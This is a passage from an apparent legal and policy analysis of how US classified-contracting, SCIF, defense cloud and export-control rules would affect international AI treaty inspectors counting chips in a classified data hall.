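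It is less clear whether the company needs a plan for inspectors who come for two days every three months to check seals. Part 117 treats an American contractor's trip abroad as a one-time visit if it normally lasts 30 days or less, but gives no such limit for foreigners visiting US sites. A company expecting repeated inspections would be wise to write a plan anyway.

During any visit, the company must keep classified material in its own custody. The inspectors could not take a classified log with them, even if officials had let them read it. The company must also keep a record of foreign visitors for a year if the visit involved access to classified information.

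### The ban on explaining the limits

Under section 117.19(e)(4), the company must not tell a foreign visitor "the scope of access authorized or of the limitations imposed by the government". This visit rule would cause particular trouble in a treaty inspection.

Part 117 gives no reason for the rule, but there are plausible ones. A visitor who sees a list of forbidden subjects learns where the secrets are, and one who knows the upper limit of an authorization will probably ask for everything it allows. The rule may also be meant to prevent false impressions, as the Pentagon's disclosure directive is, since official guidance in a 1996 *Industrial Security Letter* reminded contractors to avoid creating them.

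Under managed access, the host may hide sensitive things, but it must say that it is hiding them and offer another way to answer the compliance question. Suppose the inspectors choose ten servers in Hall D to open, and the government has put two of them off limits. Under managed access, the company would say so and offer an alternative, perhaps measuring the two servers' power draw. Under section 117.19, the company could refuse to open them but could not explain that the government had put them off limits. The inspectors would not know whether the refusal was an ordinary security restriction or an attempt to cheat.

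Silence about the limits would not even protect them very well, because inspectors could discover most of them by asking for one thing after another and noting each refusal. The rule makes more sense for a visiting engineer, who, unlike an inspector, has no right to choose which cabinets to open.

The ban applies to the contractor, so one way to deal with the conflict without changing the regulation is for a government official with the necessary disclosure authority to explain the limits instead. Part 117 already expects officials to do something similar when they tell a foreign government why they have denied a visit. Federal escorts are also an established part of treaty inspections. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *On-Site Inspection and Building Capacity Directorate* describes how the agency provides the national escort when chemical weapons inspectors visit the Defense Department's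 declared sites. The department has prepared defense facilities for treaty inspections since 1990, through a program that also includes the CIA and FBI, according to *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program* (1996).

The drawback is that the company's technicians know the equipment, but the federal escort may not. An inspector who asks why a cable runs into the back room might have to wait while a technician briefs the escort in private.

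Alternatively, the company could request a waiver. It would have to explain in writing why it could not reasonably follow the rule, propose other safeguards and say how long the waiver should last. It could not act until the government approved the request. A waiver might work for one campus, but amending the rule would be better for a treaty covering dozens of sites.

### What the company must report, and what it could lose

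The company must report attempts by anyone to get unauthorized access to classified information or to draw information out of cleared employees. An approved inspection is not unauthorized, but some questions inspectors ask during it may still need to be reported. For example, if an inspector casually asked a technician which agency used the back room, the technician should tell the security manager, who would probably have to tell DCSA. The company must also notify the FBI of actual, probable or possible espionage. Unless officials agreed beforehand which questions were a normal part of the work, an inspection conducted in good faith could produce many counterintelligence reports.

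Mistakes by the host are more serious. If an escort forgets to cover a monitor and an inspector reads the name of a classified program, the company must start an inquiry immediately. If the inquiry confirms that classified information may have been exposed, the company must report promptly to DCSA. Its final report must name the people mainly responsible and describe any disciplinary action. The company must also report any foreign visitor who breaks security procedures in a way that might expose classified information.

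DCSA can respond by invalidating the facility clearance. The company then cannot bid for new classified contracts, and can continue its existing ones only if the contracting agencies agree. DCSA can revoke the clearance if the company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information. The company must then return or dispose of all its classified material, which for a cloud provider would mean emptying Hall D.

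The government would probably hesitate to revoke the clearance of a company that runs its classified networks, especially over a single mistake such as leaving a monitor uncovered. The employees involved have less protection and could lose both their clearances and their jobs. Anyone who deliberately showed classified information to an inspector without authority could face prosecution under the espionage laws.

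Nothing in Part 117 penalizes a company for turning away a foreign inspector, so a provider acting purely out of self-interest would refuse entry until it had every approval in writing, and might refuse even then.

### Could treaty rights count as foreign influence?

A company can also lose its clearance if it comes under what section 117.11 calls foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI). This usually concerns foreign shareholders, but it also covers any other foreign interest with the power to decide matters affecting the company's management or operations, if that power could lead to unauthorized access to secrets or harm the company's work on a classified contract. A foreign government may hold the power indirectly, through a contract or "other means", and need not have used it.

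Read literally, this might include treaty inspectors. They could require the company to open servers, interrupt a customer's work or leave a monitoring device in place.

That reading is probably wrong for an ordinary right to visit and count chips. Access that the US government has approved is not unauthorized. A treaty also binds the United States rather than the company, so the inspectorate would make its demands to the government, which would then instruct the company. And most of the remedies in section 117.11 deal with matters such as foreign loans, voting shares and board seats, which suggests that its drafters were thinking of commercial control.

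A treaty right to control the machines might count as foreign influence over the provider. If the inspectorate could switch off chips remotely when it suspected a forbidden training run, a foreign body could stop work on a classified contract, which is close to what the definition of foreign influence describes. A direct contract between the company and the inspectorate, perhaps to host monitoring equipment, would also look more like foreign influence than a duty imposed by the US government would.

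It is unclear whether an international inspectorate counts as a "foreign interest." The term covers foreign governments and their representatives, entities organized under foreign law, and anyone who is not a US citizen or national. A body created by treaty does not clearly belong to any of these categories, though its foreign staff do. DCSA would also consider the sensitivity of the information and the foreign country's record of spying on the United States. Those factors would weigh against an arrangement that gave China substantial influence.

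If DCSA did find foreign influence, the company could usually keep its clearance while it negotiated a remedy in good faith. But the usual remedies, such as repaying a foreign loan or canceling a foreign contract, would be of limited use because the company cannot change the treaty. It could put its classified business into a separate unit, but the inspectors would still want to visit that unit. Providers would therefore want DCSA to rule on the question before a treaty took effect.

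The question may soon matter for unclassified work too. In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed extending foreign-influence reviews to unclassified contracts and subcontracts worth $5 million. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) says this would affect more than 37,000 entities. The proposal uses the definition of foreign influence in section 117.11 (McGuireWoods, *DoW Proposed Rule Would Impose New FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements*, 2026). It would cover commercial services only if a senior official found a security risk, so many ordinary cloud contracts might be exempt. But if DCSA decided that treaty inspections in Hall D amounted to foreign influence, the same reasoning could threaten a provider's unclassified defense work.

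### What is forbidden and what needs approval

Most of these provisions are conditional bans, which the right official can lift. The table applies them to Hall D.

| Provision | Effect on the company | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 117.15(h)(5) | Forbids disclosing classified information to foreign persons | A contract term, plus written authorization from the agency that controls the information |
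| 117.19(b)(3) | Forbids disclosing other non-public government information to them | A contract term |
| 117.19(e)(3), classified visits | Requires a request from the visitor's government and a US decision | Approval by the US agency, with the company's agreement |
| 117.19(e)(3), after a denial | Forbids disclosing anything outside the public domain during the visit | A new decision by the US agency |
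| 117.19(e)(4), limits on access | Forbids the company to tell visitors what the limits are | A waiver, or an explanation by a government official |
| 117.19(e)(4), custody | Forbids giving visitors custody of classified material | An authorized transfer to an official government courier |
| 117.19(e)(4), long stays | Normally requires a technology control plan | A DCSA finding that existing procedures are adequate |
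| 117.23(e) | Forbids disclosing nuclear weapons data | A formal agreement for cooperation under the Atomic Energy Act |
| 117.11 | Does not forbid visits, but puts the clearance at risk if treaty rights count as foreign influence | A DCSA ruling or an accepted remedy |

The company cannot authorize a visit without the government's approval because the classified information in Hall D belongs to its customers. The company owns the building and perhaps the chips, but agencies gave it access to that information only for particular contracts. It can still refuse a visit that the government has approved.

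Part 117 restricts the agencies much less than the company. Under section 117.2(b), it does not limit an agency's power to give anyone access to its own classified information, as long as the agency follows the classification order and disclosure policies. An agency that wanted the inspectors in Hall D could therefore authorize the disclosure, amend its contract and send an official to do the explaining. It would still need the company's agreement and, for the back room, the intelligence agency's.

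## Access rules for intelligence rooms and defense cloud systems

Even if both agencies agree to release Hall D's chip counts and amend their contracts so that the company can take part, the inspectors cannot simply walk in. The room at the back and the computers throughout the hall have separate security approvals, which a badly run visit could put at risk. Intelligence-community rules govern the room, a SCIF containing 800 chips. Defense Department cloud rules govern the other 3,200 chips, and probably the SCIF's chips too if the intelligence agency is part of the department, as the National Security Agency is.

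### How a room becomes a SCIF

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), usually called ICD 705, requires SCI to be kept inside accredited SCIFs. The head of each intelligence agency can accredit a room or withdraw its accreditation, and may delegate that power to a single accrediting official.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) sets out the detailed requirements for walls, doors, alarms, soundproofing, telephones and visitors. The center, part of the national intelligence director's office, also manages an inventory of SCIFs, so officials drafting a treaty declaration would know which rooms to ask about. The inventory need not record how many chips are in them, however.

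Before approving a room, the accrediting official or a deputy inspects it and reviews its construction plan, operating procedures and emergency plan. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016) also requires re-evaluation at least every five years. The agency must accredit the room again, to current standards, after major modifications or a change in the threat or the work's sensitivity.

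Treaty inspections might trigger that requirement. A monitoring device wired into the racks could count as a major modification, and regular visits by a rival's inspectors could count as a change in the threat. The standard defines neither term, so the agency's security officials would have to decide.

Re-accreditation could soon become much more expensive. In *Leasing SCIF Space* (October 2025), Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore described new requirements for radio-frequency shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, and expected that many existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild. But on May 4, 2026, the center withdrew the requirement for upgrade plans that many contractors had built around a 2028 timeline, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*. Version 1.5.1 of the specifications, from July 2021, is still the baseline, though a revision is coming.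 The center has said that existing rooms will not be exempt from future requirements.

If an inspection forced the agency to re-accredit its room after the revision, the company might have to rebuild the room first. Cushman & Wakefield estimates that planning, construction and accreditation take 12 to 24 months or longer. Meanwhile, the agency would need somewhere else to do the work of 800 chips, so the accrediting official has a strong reason to object to anything that might require re-accreditation.

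The rules allow some flexibility. An accrediting official can approve a "mitigation", a verifiable, nonstandard method that achieves the purpose of a requirement. If no mitigation is good enough, the agency head can waive the requirement or delegate that power to one senior official other than the accrediting official. ICD 705 allows a waiver only for a documented mission need. It does not define the term, but a presidential instruction to carry out a treaty would probably qualify. Other intelligence agencies can lose the right to use a room if it has a waiver.

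A mitigation or waiver changes only the security standard for a room. Showing a foreigner the SCI in that room still requires a disclosure decision under ICD 403.

### Who may enter

Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's specifications, staff must promptly admit American security inspectors who hold the clearance and SCI approval required for the room. A treaty inspector has neither, so this rule would not give them a right of entry, even if the visit were called an inspection.

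Anyone else without SCI approval is a visitor. A visitor may enter if staff have first protected the classified material and an approved person who knows the room's procedures escorts the visitor the whole time. Electricians and air-conditioning engineers enter SCIFs this way.

The escort's job includes controlling what visitors can see and hear, even when they are intelligence officers. When people in a SCIF lack approval for a particular compartment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's accreditation standard requires controls on their "physical, visual, and acoustic access" to it, which includes glancing at a screen or overhearing a remark.

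The escort rule therefore allows an uncleared person to enter the room but not to learn SCI there. The four inspectors' access depends on whether the agency can bring them to the racks without exposing any SCI it has not agreed to release.

The specifications also restrict portable devices that can record or transmit. They sort devices by risk and require official approval and countermeasures before staff bring in the riskier ones. The inspectors would have to leave their phones, smartwatches and laptops outside, and a handheld scanner for serial numbers would need approval. If each server holds eight chips, the SCIF has 100 servers, so two people with a printed list could check the serial numbers without a scanner in a day or two.

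One chapter covers "Second Party" personnel, meaning officers from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Some work inside American agencies and others serve as liaison officers. The chapter sets personnel, physical and technical standards an agency must meet before it places them in a US SCIF, and it applies only where an authorized agreement already exists. Nothing comparable covers NATO allies in general, let alone an international inspectorate or China.

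This gap would be easier to fix than most of the obstacles at Hall D. The center calls the specifications a "living document", and its acting director added the current version of the chapter by memorandum in July 2021, effective on signature. The center could add a chapter for treaty inspectors the same way, without waiting for Congress, though every agency with a SCIF would want a say in the text.

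### Why a data hall is harder to sanitize than an office

Staff can prepare an intelligence analyst's office for an electrician's visit in a few minutes. They warn their colleagues, lock papers in a safe, switch off the monitors and stop talking about work, leaving desks and chairs that reveal almost nothing.

The racks, cabling and labels in a data hall can all reveal classified facts, and running servers cannot be put away in a safe. Even with every label covered, an engineer could learn something from the type of network switch or from which racks are giving off heat.

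Switching the servers off would help with some of this, because screens and status lights would go dark and the chips' working memory would lose its contents. But it would also destroy the evidence about whether a training run was under way. The inspectors would see idle machines whether or not the host had stopped a forbidden run that morning.

A shutdown would not hide the number of chips either. If that number is SCI and the agency won't release it before the visit, there is no lawful way to let the inspectors count the chips, even under close escort.

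The agency could also temporarily de-accredit the room as a SCIF, which means removing the SCI and the "observable elements of the mission's operation". The accrediting official may approve re-accreditation if the room has been de-accredited for less than a year and staff have continued to protect it at the Secret level. The agency could therefore move its work elsewhere, remove the drives, let the inspectors count the servers and then apply for re-accreditation.

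This might work once, for a baseline count, but it would be impractical for visits every three months. It also works only if the racks are not among the observable elements the agency has to remove. The accrediting official would probably want specialists to sweep the room for listening devices before any SCI was brought back.

Inspectors would have a better opportunity in a new hall, where they could count and tag the chips after the company installs them and before the room holds any SCI. The agency would still worry about planted bugs, and the number of chips might still be secret, but there would be no live intelligence work to hide.

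### Emanations and measuring instruments

Computers leak information through unintended physical effects. A changing current in a wire produces a weak radio signal. A processor's power draw varies with its workload, and components in a power supply can make faint sounds that vary with the load. An eavesdropper who records these effects can sometimes reconstruct the data from them. During the Second World War, engineers at Bell Laboratories showed that they could recover much of the text passing through one of the US military's encryption machines by recording its electrical pulses from a building across the street.

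TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study of these leaks and the defenses against them. The defenses include metal enclosures, shielded cables, filters on power lines, and fiber-optic links, which carry light and so give off no radio signal. Distance also helps, because the signals weaken as they travel. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires a review by a certified TEMPEST specialist as part of accreditation.

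Most of these defenses are designed to stop an eavesdropper outside the room. An inspector's instrument would be inside the shielding, perhaps within a meter of the servers. The inspector would also measure some of the same things as a spy, because telling a training run from ordinary use by its pattern of power draw requires collecting information that the machines leak about their work.

How much the measurement reveals depends heavily on how often the instrument takes a reading. A meter that records average power every 15 minutes produces 96 readings a day, or 8,640 over a 90-day training run. Those readings are enough to show that the chips were busy day and night for three months, but far too few to recover anyone's prompt. An instrument that takes a million readings a second collects 86.4 billion a day, and a TEMPEST specialist would have to assume that they might contain secrets.

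When readings are averaged over 15 minutes, a busy service that answers questions around the clock may look much like a training run. More frequent readings would help inspectors tell the two apart. The host and the inspectorate would have to find a rate that reveals the type of work but not its content, and nobody has published one that a US agency has accepted for a classified hall.

If technicians install the meter on the supply line outside the SCIF's power filters, it picks up only what an eavesdropper on that line already could. It would then raise few new TEMPEST concerns, although its readings might still be classified.

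### Approving the computers

The accrediting official for a SCIF approves the room but not the computers in it. The computers come under Intelligence Community Directive 503, first issued in 2008, which covers security risks in intelligence agencies' information systems. Under the directive, an authorizing official examines a system's safeguards and remaining weaknesses, weighs them against the agency's need for the system, and decides whether it may operate.

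Inspectors who only looked at racks would mainly concern the official who accredits the room. If they left a monitoring device behind, it would also concern the official who authorizes the computer systems. The rules for agencies that share a SCIF give some idea of how officials might treat such a device. If a second agency wants to use the first one's computers, the authorizing official for those computers must agree. If it brings its own system into the room, security staff from both agencies must coordinate. A device designed partly by a foreign government would surely get at least as much scrutiny.

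ICD 503 is based on weighing risks, so an authorizing official has discretion to accept a treaty device. A sensor clamped around a power cable would be the easiest to accept, because it has no connection for sending commands to the servers. A device that taps the network would be much harder to accept, because it would handle classified traffic.

The Defense Department has a separate process for commercial clouds, in which its IT agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency, reviews each company's security plan against cloud security requirements. Those requirements also limit who may work on the systems. Even for sensitive unclassified data, the department required people with access to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. One of its largest suppliers worked around that rule for nearly a decade before the practice became public in 2025.

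### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, the news organization ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. An engineer would take on a maintenance request, meet an American "digital escort" in a video call, and send commands to the escort, who entered them into the federal system on the engineer's behalf.

The systems were at Impact Levels 4 and 5, the levels just below classified. They held material that directly supports military operations, but nothing as sensitive as the material in Hall D.

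Microsoft developed the escort arrangement in the mid-2010s, when it was competing for federal cloud business. Indy Crowley, the program manager who presented the company's case to the government, told ProPublica that defense officials raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. Crowley considered this too expensive to do widely and called escorts "the path of least resistance". A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy had opposed escorts as too risky.

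The weak point was the escorts' technical skill. A staffing company, Insight Global, advertised for escorts in January 2025, with pay starting at $18 an hour. Applicants needed a Secret clearance, but specific technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have". Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. One escort said, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, agreed that an escort would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious.

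Microsoft said that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that an internal review checked requests for safety. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the model, cited audit logs as a further safeguard and called the remaining risk "minimal". Erickson thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems. ProPublica identified no attack through an escorted session, but noted that one would be difficult to detect.

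The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes security standards for civilian agencies, had already recommended that anyone escorting uncleared or foreign technicians on physical maintenance visits be both cleared and technically qualified. Microsoft's escorts were usually cleared but not technically qualified.

The government had approved the arrangement without clearly understanding it. Microsoft submitted a 125-page security plan in February 2025, which ProPublica obtained that August. The plan mentioned "escorted access" for staff who had not passed screening, but did not mention China or foreign engineers. The Defense Information Systems Agency accepted it. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, called this a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

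Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the first report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems. But the department told ProPublica in August that escorted foreigners doing "infrastructure support" might be an acceptable risk, depending partly on their country of origin, and that they would have view-only access.

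In September 2025, the department adopted a similar position in its cloud security requirements. As ProPublica reported, only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" may now work on the systems. Their escorts must be qualified in the technology concerned. Companies must also keep logs that identify the escort and the escorted person, list that person's country of origin, and record the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

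The September rule covers a vendor's own workforce, not treaty inspectors, but it is the closest thing the department has to a policy on escorted foreigners in its clouds, and parts of it would suit an inspection well. A qualified escort would know whether an inspector's question about a network switch was innocent. The rule also allows for view-only access, which would probably let three of the inspectors count chips if they came from countries the department does not regard as adversaries. Replacing a monitoring device would be hands-on work, so the company's technicians might have to do it while the inspectors watched.

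### The ban in the 2026 defense act

Congress went further in Section 1692 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became Public Law 119-60 on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. ProPublica reported that the section requires the defense secretary to deny people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea direct or indirect access to the department's clouds.

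Whether the section bars the Chinese inspector at Hall D depends on what makes someone a person "from" China, and accounts of the section disagree on this. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), an analysis for government contractors, describes a ban on citizens of the countries covered, wherever they are. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025), which covered the final bill on its release, describes a ban on people "physically located in certain nations". ProPublica used both "based in" and "from".

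The citizenship test appeared in an earlier draft. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025) proposed barring citizens of a "foreign country of concern" from using, maintaining, accessing or receiving information about any Defense Department cloud system, even under an American's supervision. That draft's heading referred to individuals "who are not citizens of the United States or allied countries", while the heading GovWin gives for Section 1692 refers only to "certain individuals". The change suggests that negotiators rewrote the test, and GovWin's summary follows the draft so closely that it may describe the older version. The location test is therefore somewhat more likely to be the law.

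The draft's definitions are also important. "Directly access" included physically accessing a system. "Indirectly access" included obtaining information from it about technical details such as configurations, network architecture and performance metrics. Standing at an open server in Hall D would probably be direct access on that definition, and reading a report on what was inside it would be indirect access. If the enacted section uses similar definitions, the two tests would work out like this:

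| Person | Citizenship test | Location test |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese inspector in Hall D | Banned | Allowed |
| A Brazilian inspector in Hall D | Allowed | Allowed |
| A Chinese analyst at an inspectorate in Vienna, reading the technical findings | Banned | Allowed |
| A Chinese official in Beijing, reading the technical findings | Banned | Banned |
| A Brazilian diplomat in Beijing, reading the technical findings | Allowed | Banned |

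Section 1692 probably does not bar a Chinese inspector on US soil, but the company could not safely rely on that reading. If the reading were wrong, the company would be violating a law that Congress wrote to keep Chinese citizens out of military cloud systems. It would want a written ruling from the Defense Department before the inspector arrived.

The fourth row may be the bigger problem for a treaty, because its result is the same under both tests. China would want to know what its inspector had found. If the findings included server configurations or power readings from Hall D, sending them to Beijing could give someone there indirect access to a Defense Department system. Reporting only that the US declaration was correct would carry much less risk.

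Read literally, the draft would have barred a Chinese citizen from receiving any information about a Defense Department cloud system, apparently including press releases. It might also have covered Halls A, B and C if a Pentagon office hosted a public website there, since the department allows some unclassified work to run in ordinary commercial regions. The department would almost certainly interpret such language more narrowly, but it would do so under congressional scrutiny.

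Section 1692 may not allow waivers. The draft had no waiver provision, and neither ProPublica nor GovWin mentions one in the final act. GovWin also says the ban does not exempt supervised personnel. If the ban allows no exceptions, it is harder to overcome than the SCIF rules. An agency head can waive a requirement of ICD 705, and the intelligence director's office can rewrite the technical specifications. No official could use those powers to set aside an act of Congress, so the consent of the Defense Department and the intelligence agency would not be enough to admit the Chinese inspector to Hall D under the citizenship test.

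The act required the secretary to brief the congressional defense committees on the new controls by June 1, 2026, and requires annual briefings for three years after that. According to ProPublica, the briefings must include recommendations for new legislation. If the department expected treaty inspections, it could use a briefing to propose an exception for escorted inspectors and the findings they send home.

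## When an inspection counts as an export

Under US law, revealing controlled technology to a foreigner is an export, even if it happens in an American data center. So the security manager must also find out whether anything the inspectors see, hear or take away needs an export license. This question is separate from secrecy and would already have come up in the commercial halls, where nothing is classified.

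Most of the inspectors' work would need no license, because no one can learn how to build a chip from a chip count or a serial number. Logs and technical explanations are more likely to need one, especially if they show how a military system works. The Chinese inspector poses a special problem, because the arms rules come close to banning Americans from showing Chinese citizens anything they cover.

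### Two sets of rules

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), 22 CFR Parts 120–130, which cover weapons and other military items on the US Munitions List. They also cover "technical data", which is broadly the information needed to design, make, operate or repair those items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), 15 CFR Parts 730–774, which cover nearly everything else, including "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses. A company checks the Munitions List first, because items on it are generally outside the EAR. A willful violation of either set of rules can bring up to 20 years in prison.

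Hall D probably contains items of both sorts:

| What is in the hall | Rules that usually apply |
|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | EAR |
| Network designs | EAR for an ordinary commercial design, ITAR for one specific to a military system on the Munitions List |
| Security software | EAR for commercial encryption, ITAR for encryption designed for military or intelligence use |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Probably EAR for a general-purpose model, perhaps ITAR if someone has adapted it for a weapon |
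| Military applications | ITAR if the Munitions List covers them, otherwise EAR |

Classifying information can move it from the EAR to the ITAR, because the Munitions List has a category for classified articles and technical data not listed elsewhere on it. Hall D's chips are commercial products, but if the number of chips is Secret, the government could argue that the number is ITAR technical data. That would be an odd result, since knowing the number doesn't help anyone build anything. A cautious company would still ask the State Department before assuming that the ITAR did not apply.

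### Chip and model rules in late 2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses to export advanced chips and, as GAO explains, the weights of the most advanced AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026. The rescission removed ECCN 4E091, the control-list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

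The November rule also restricts exports of advanced chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If the example chip performs 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, its rating is 16,000:

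12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

Hall D has more than five times that many, but the restriction does not affect it because its chips are staying in the United States.

Inspectors might ask to run a test program on one of Hall D's servers. BIS has held since 2009 that providing computing power to a foreigner is not in itself an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows that position for chips exported to data centers, but it probably does not affect a brief test in Hall D. The company would still have to make sure the test did not reveal controlled technology.

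### When looking becomes a release

Both sets of rules depend on the word "release". Under section 734.15 of the EAR, reproduced in BIS's *Release*, a company releases technology or source code when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when someone passes it on orally or in writing. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, make, use or maintain an item. A release to a foreign person inside the United States is called a deemed export.

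Section 120.56 of the ITAR, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Release*, has nearly the same test for technical data. An inspection counts if it reveals technical data about a defense article. A spoken or written exchange of such data also counts.

BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that a brief look at an item does not necessarily release the technology needed to make it. A chance to learn something is also not a release if the visitor does not learn it. The secrecy rules for contractors are stricter, because they count the ability and opportunity to learn classified information as access.

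The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Revisions to Definition of Export and Related Definitions* (2016) takes a similar position and confirms that attributes such as size and weight are not technical data. But the department declined to limit the rule to "close" inspection, because a visitor might learn technical data from some defense articles without looking closely. It also warned that anyone who lets in a foreigner who then views technical data is the exporter. At Hall D, the exporter would probably be the company.

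Under the EAR, releasing source code, the version that programmers write and read, is a deemed export, but releasing object code, the compiled version that a computer runs, is not. The ITAR cover both. Giving an inspector a compiled copy of a commercial security program would not trigger the EAR's deemed export rule, though taking the copy abroad would be an ordinary export. If the program were on the Munitions List, giving the inspector the copy would itself be an export.

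Under both regimes, giving someone a password can require the same permission as giving them the controlled data it protects. If the inspectors want to see a log, a company technician should therefore enter the password and open the log for them.

### The inspectors' acts, one by one

A release requires a license only if the rules restrict that technology for that person. The table below covers only unclassified information. If the information is classified, the company also needs disclosure authority, and the ITAR are more likely to apply.

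| Act | Under the EAR | Under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Counting racks or chips | Not a release, since a quantity is not technology | Not a release |
| Reading a serial number | Not a release | Not a release |
| Looking inside an open server | Usually not a release if the server is a standard commercial model | A release if the server contains military hardware and its design is visible |
| Photographing a circuit board | Usually not a release, but a sharp picture of an unpublished design might be | A release if the picture shows how a military item works or how to make it |
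| Taking a job log | Not a release if the log gives only times and chip numbers. Source code or engineering details could make it one | A release if the log reveals how a military application works |
| Carrying away a power reading | Rarely a release, though the meter may need its own permission to leave | Possibly a release if the reading reveals a military system's performance |
| Receiving a written answer | Depends on the content | Depends on the content |

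Job logs vary the most in what they reveal. A line recording that a job used 512 chips for nine hours contains no technology. The same log might record the command that started the job, with file names and settings that describe a targeting program. A technician who gives the inspectors only the time and chip columns avoids most of the problem and still provides what they need to look for a large training run.

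Written answers are easier to control than conversation because a lawyer can read them first. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* puts published information and "non-proprietary system descriptions" outside the EAR. The company could therefore tell the inspectors that each server holds eight chips and send them the manufacturer's public data sheet, but an unpublished wiring diagram would need review. Part 125 of the ITAR requires a license for spoken, visual or written disclosure of technical data about anything on the Munitions List, unless an exemption applies.

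### What nationality changes

Under the EAR, a deemed export goes to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, it goes to every country where the recipient holds or has ever held citizenship, and to any where they hold permanent residency. Suppose one of the four inspectors gave up Russian citizenship after becoming a Brazilian citizen. A release to this inspector would be an export to Brazil under the EAR, but to both Brazil and Russia under the ITAR.

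Working for an international body does not change this. International civil servants promise not to take instructions from their home governments, but they keep their citizenship, and both sets of rules treat the organization itself as a foreign person. An exemption in section 126.18 of the ITAR can let an organization share technical data with employees of several nationalities after screening them, but it covers only unclassified data that the State Department has already authorized the organization to receive.

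For commercial chips, the Chinese inspector's nationality may matter less than one would expect. *Regional stability*, in the eCFR's June 2026 text, exempts deemed exports from the main license requirements for advanced chip technology going to China. The November rule amended that section, so the company's lawyers would need to confirm that the exemption remains. If so, a Chinese citizen could learn something about an AI chip's design in an American data hall without the license required to send the same information to Beijing. Other controls, such as those on encryption technology, might still apply.

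Commerce is stricter about chip manufacturing. The same section contains a similar exemption for the technology used to make the newest type of transistor, but most Chinese citizens don't qualify for it. Inspectors in a data hall would have no reason to see that technology.

### The arms embargo on China

The ITAR are much stricter. Section 126.1 sets a policy of denying licenses for China, and most of the regulations' exemptions do not apply to exports there. The section also lists Russia. A company that knows of a proposed transfer to one of these countries must tell the State Department, so the duty to report could arise before the visit if the security manager expected the Chinese inspector to see technical data.

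The State Department can make exceptions to its own regulations when this serves US interests, but a statute also restricts arms exports to China. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress suspended licenses for exporting Munitions List items to China. The president can lift the suspension, in whole or in part, by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest. Presidents used this power in the 1990s to let American satellites fly on Chinese rockets, so a narrow waiver for treaty inspections would have a precedent of sorts.

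Moving an item from the Munitions List to Commerce's list would not necessarily help. Commerce's list includes less sensitive military items known as the "600 series", and BIS follows the State Department's embargo policy when it reviews license applications for them.

In Hall D, then, the company's best protection is to keep technical data out of the inspectors' sight, since they can count the chips that run a targeting program without knowing what the program does.

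### Exceptions for existing inspectorates

Commerce already allows exports for two kinds of international inspection under License Exception GOV (section 740.11 of the EAR), which lets a company export without applying for a license if it meets the stated conditions. The June 2026 text is in the eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

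Paragraph (a) covers the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and Euratom, its European counterpart. American suppliers may send them equipment and software for official safeguards work. The agencies must keep control of the equipment and return it to their own offices when they no longer need it. The paragraph does not cover technology, so it does not protect a host whose visitors learn something during an inspection. It also excludes controlled encryption items, so an AI inspectorate under the same terms might be unable to receive a monitoring device that encrypted its reports.

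Paragraph (d) would be a better model. It covers the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit chemical plants in the United States and elsewhere. It authorizes the release of controlled technology relating to an inspection site, including what foreign inspectors learn by looking at American equipment or talking to staff. It also covers technology used to train the inspectors.

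The chemical exception has limits that would matter in a data hall. It does not let inspectors export samples they collect in the United States, and the closest AI equivalents of a sample would be a copied log or a removed chip. It covers 600-series items only for a group of close allies, and it requires strict protection of confidential business information.

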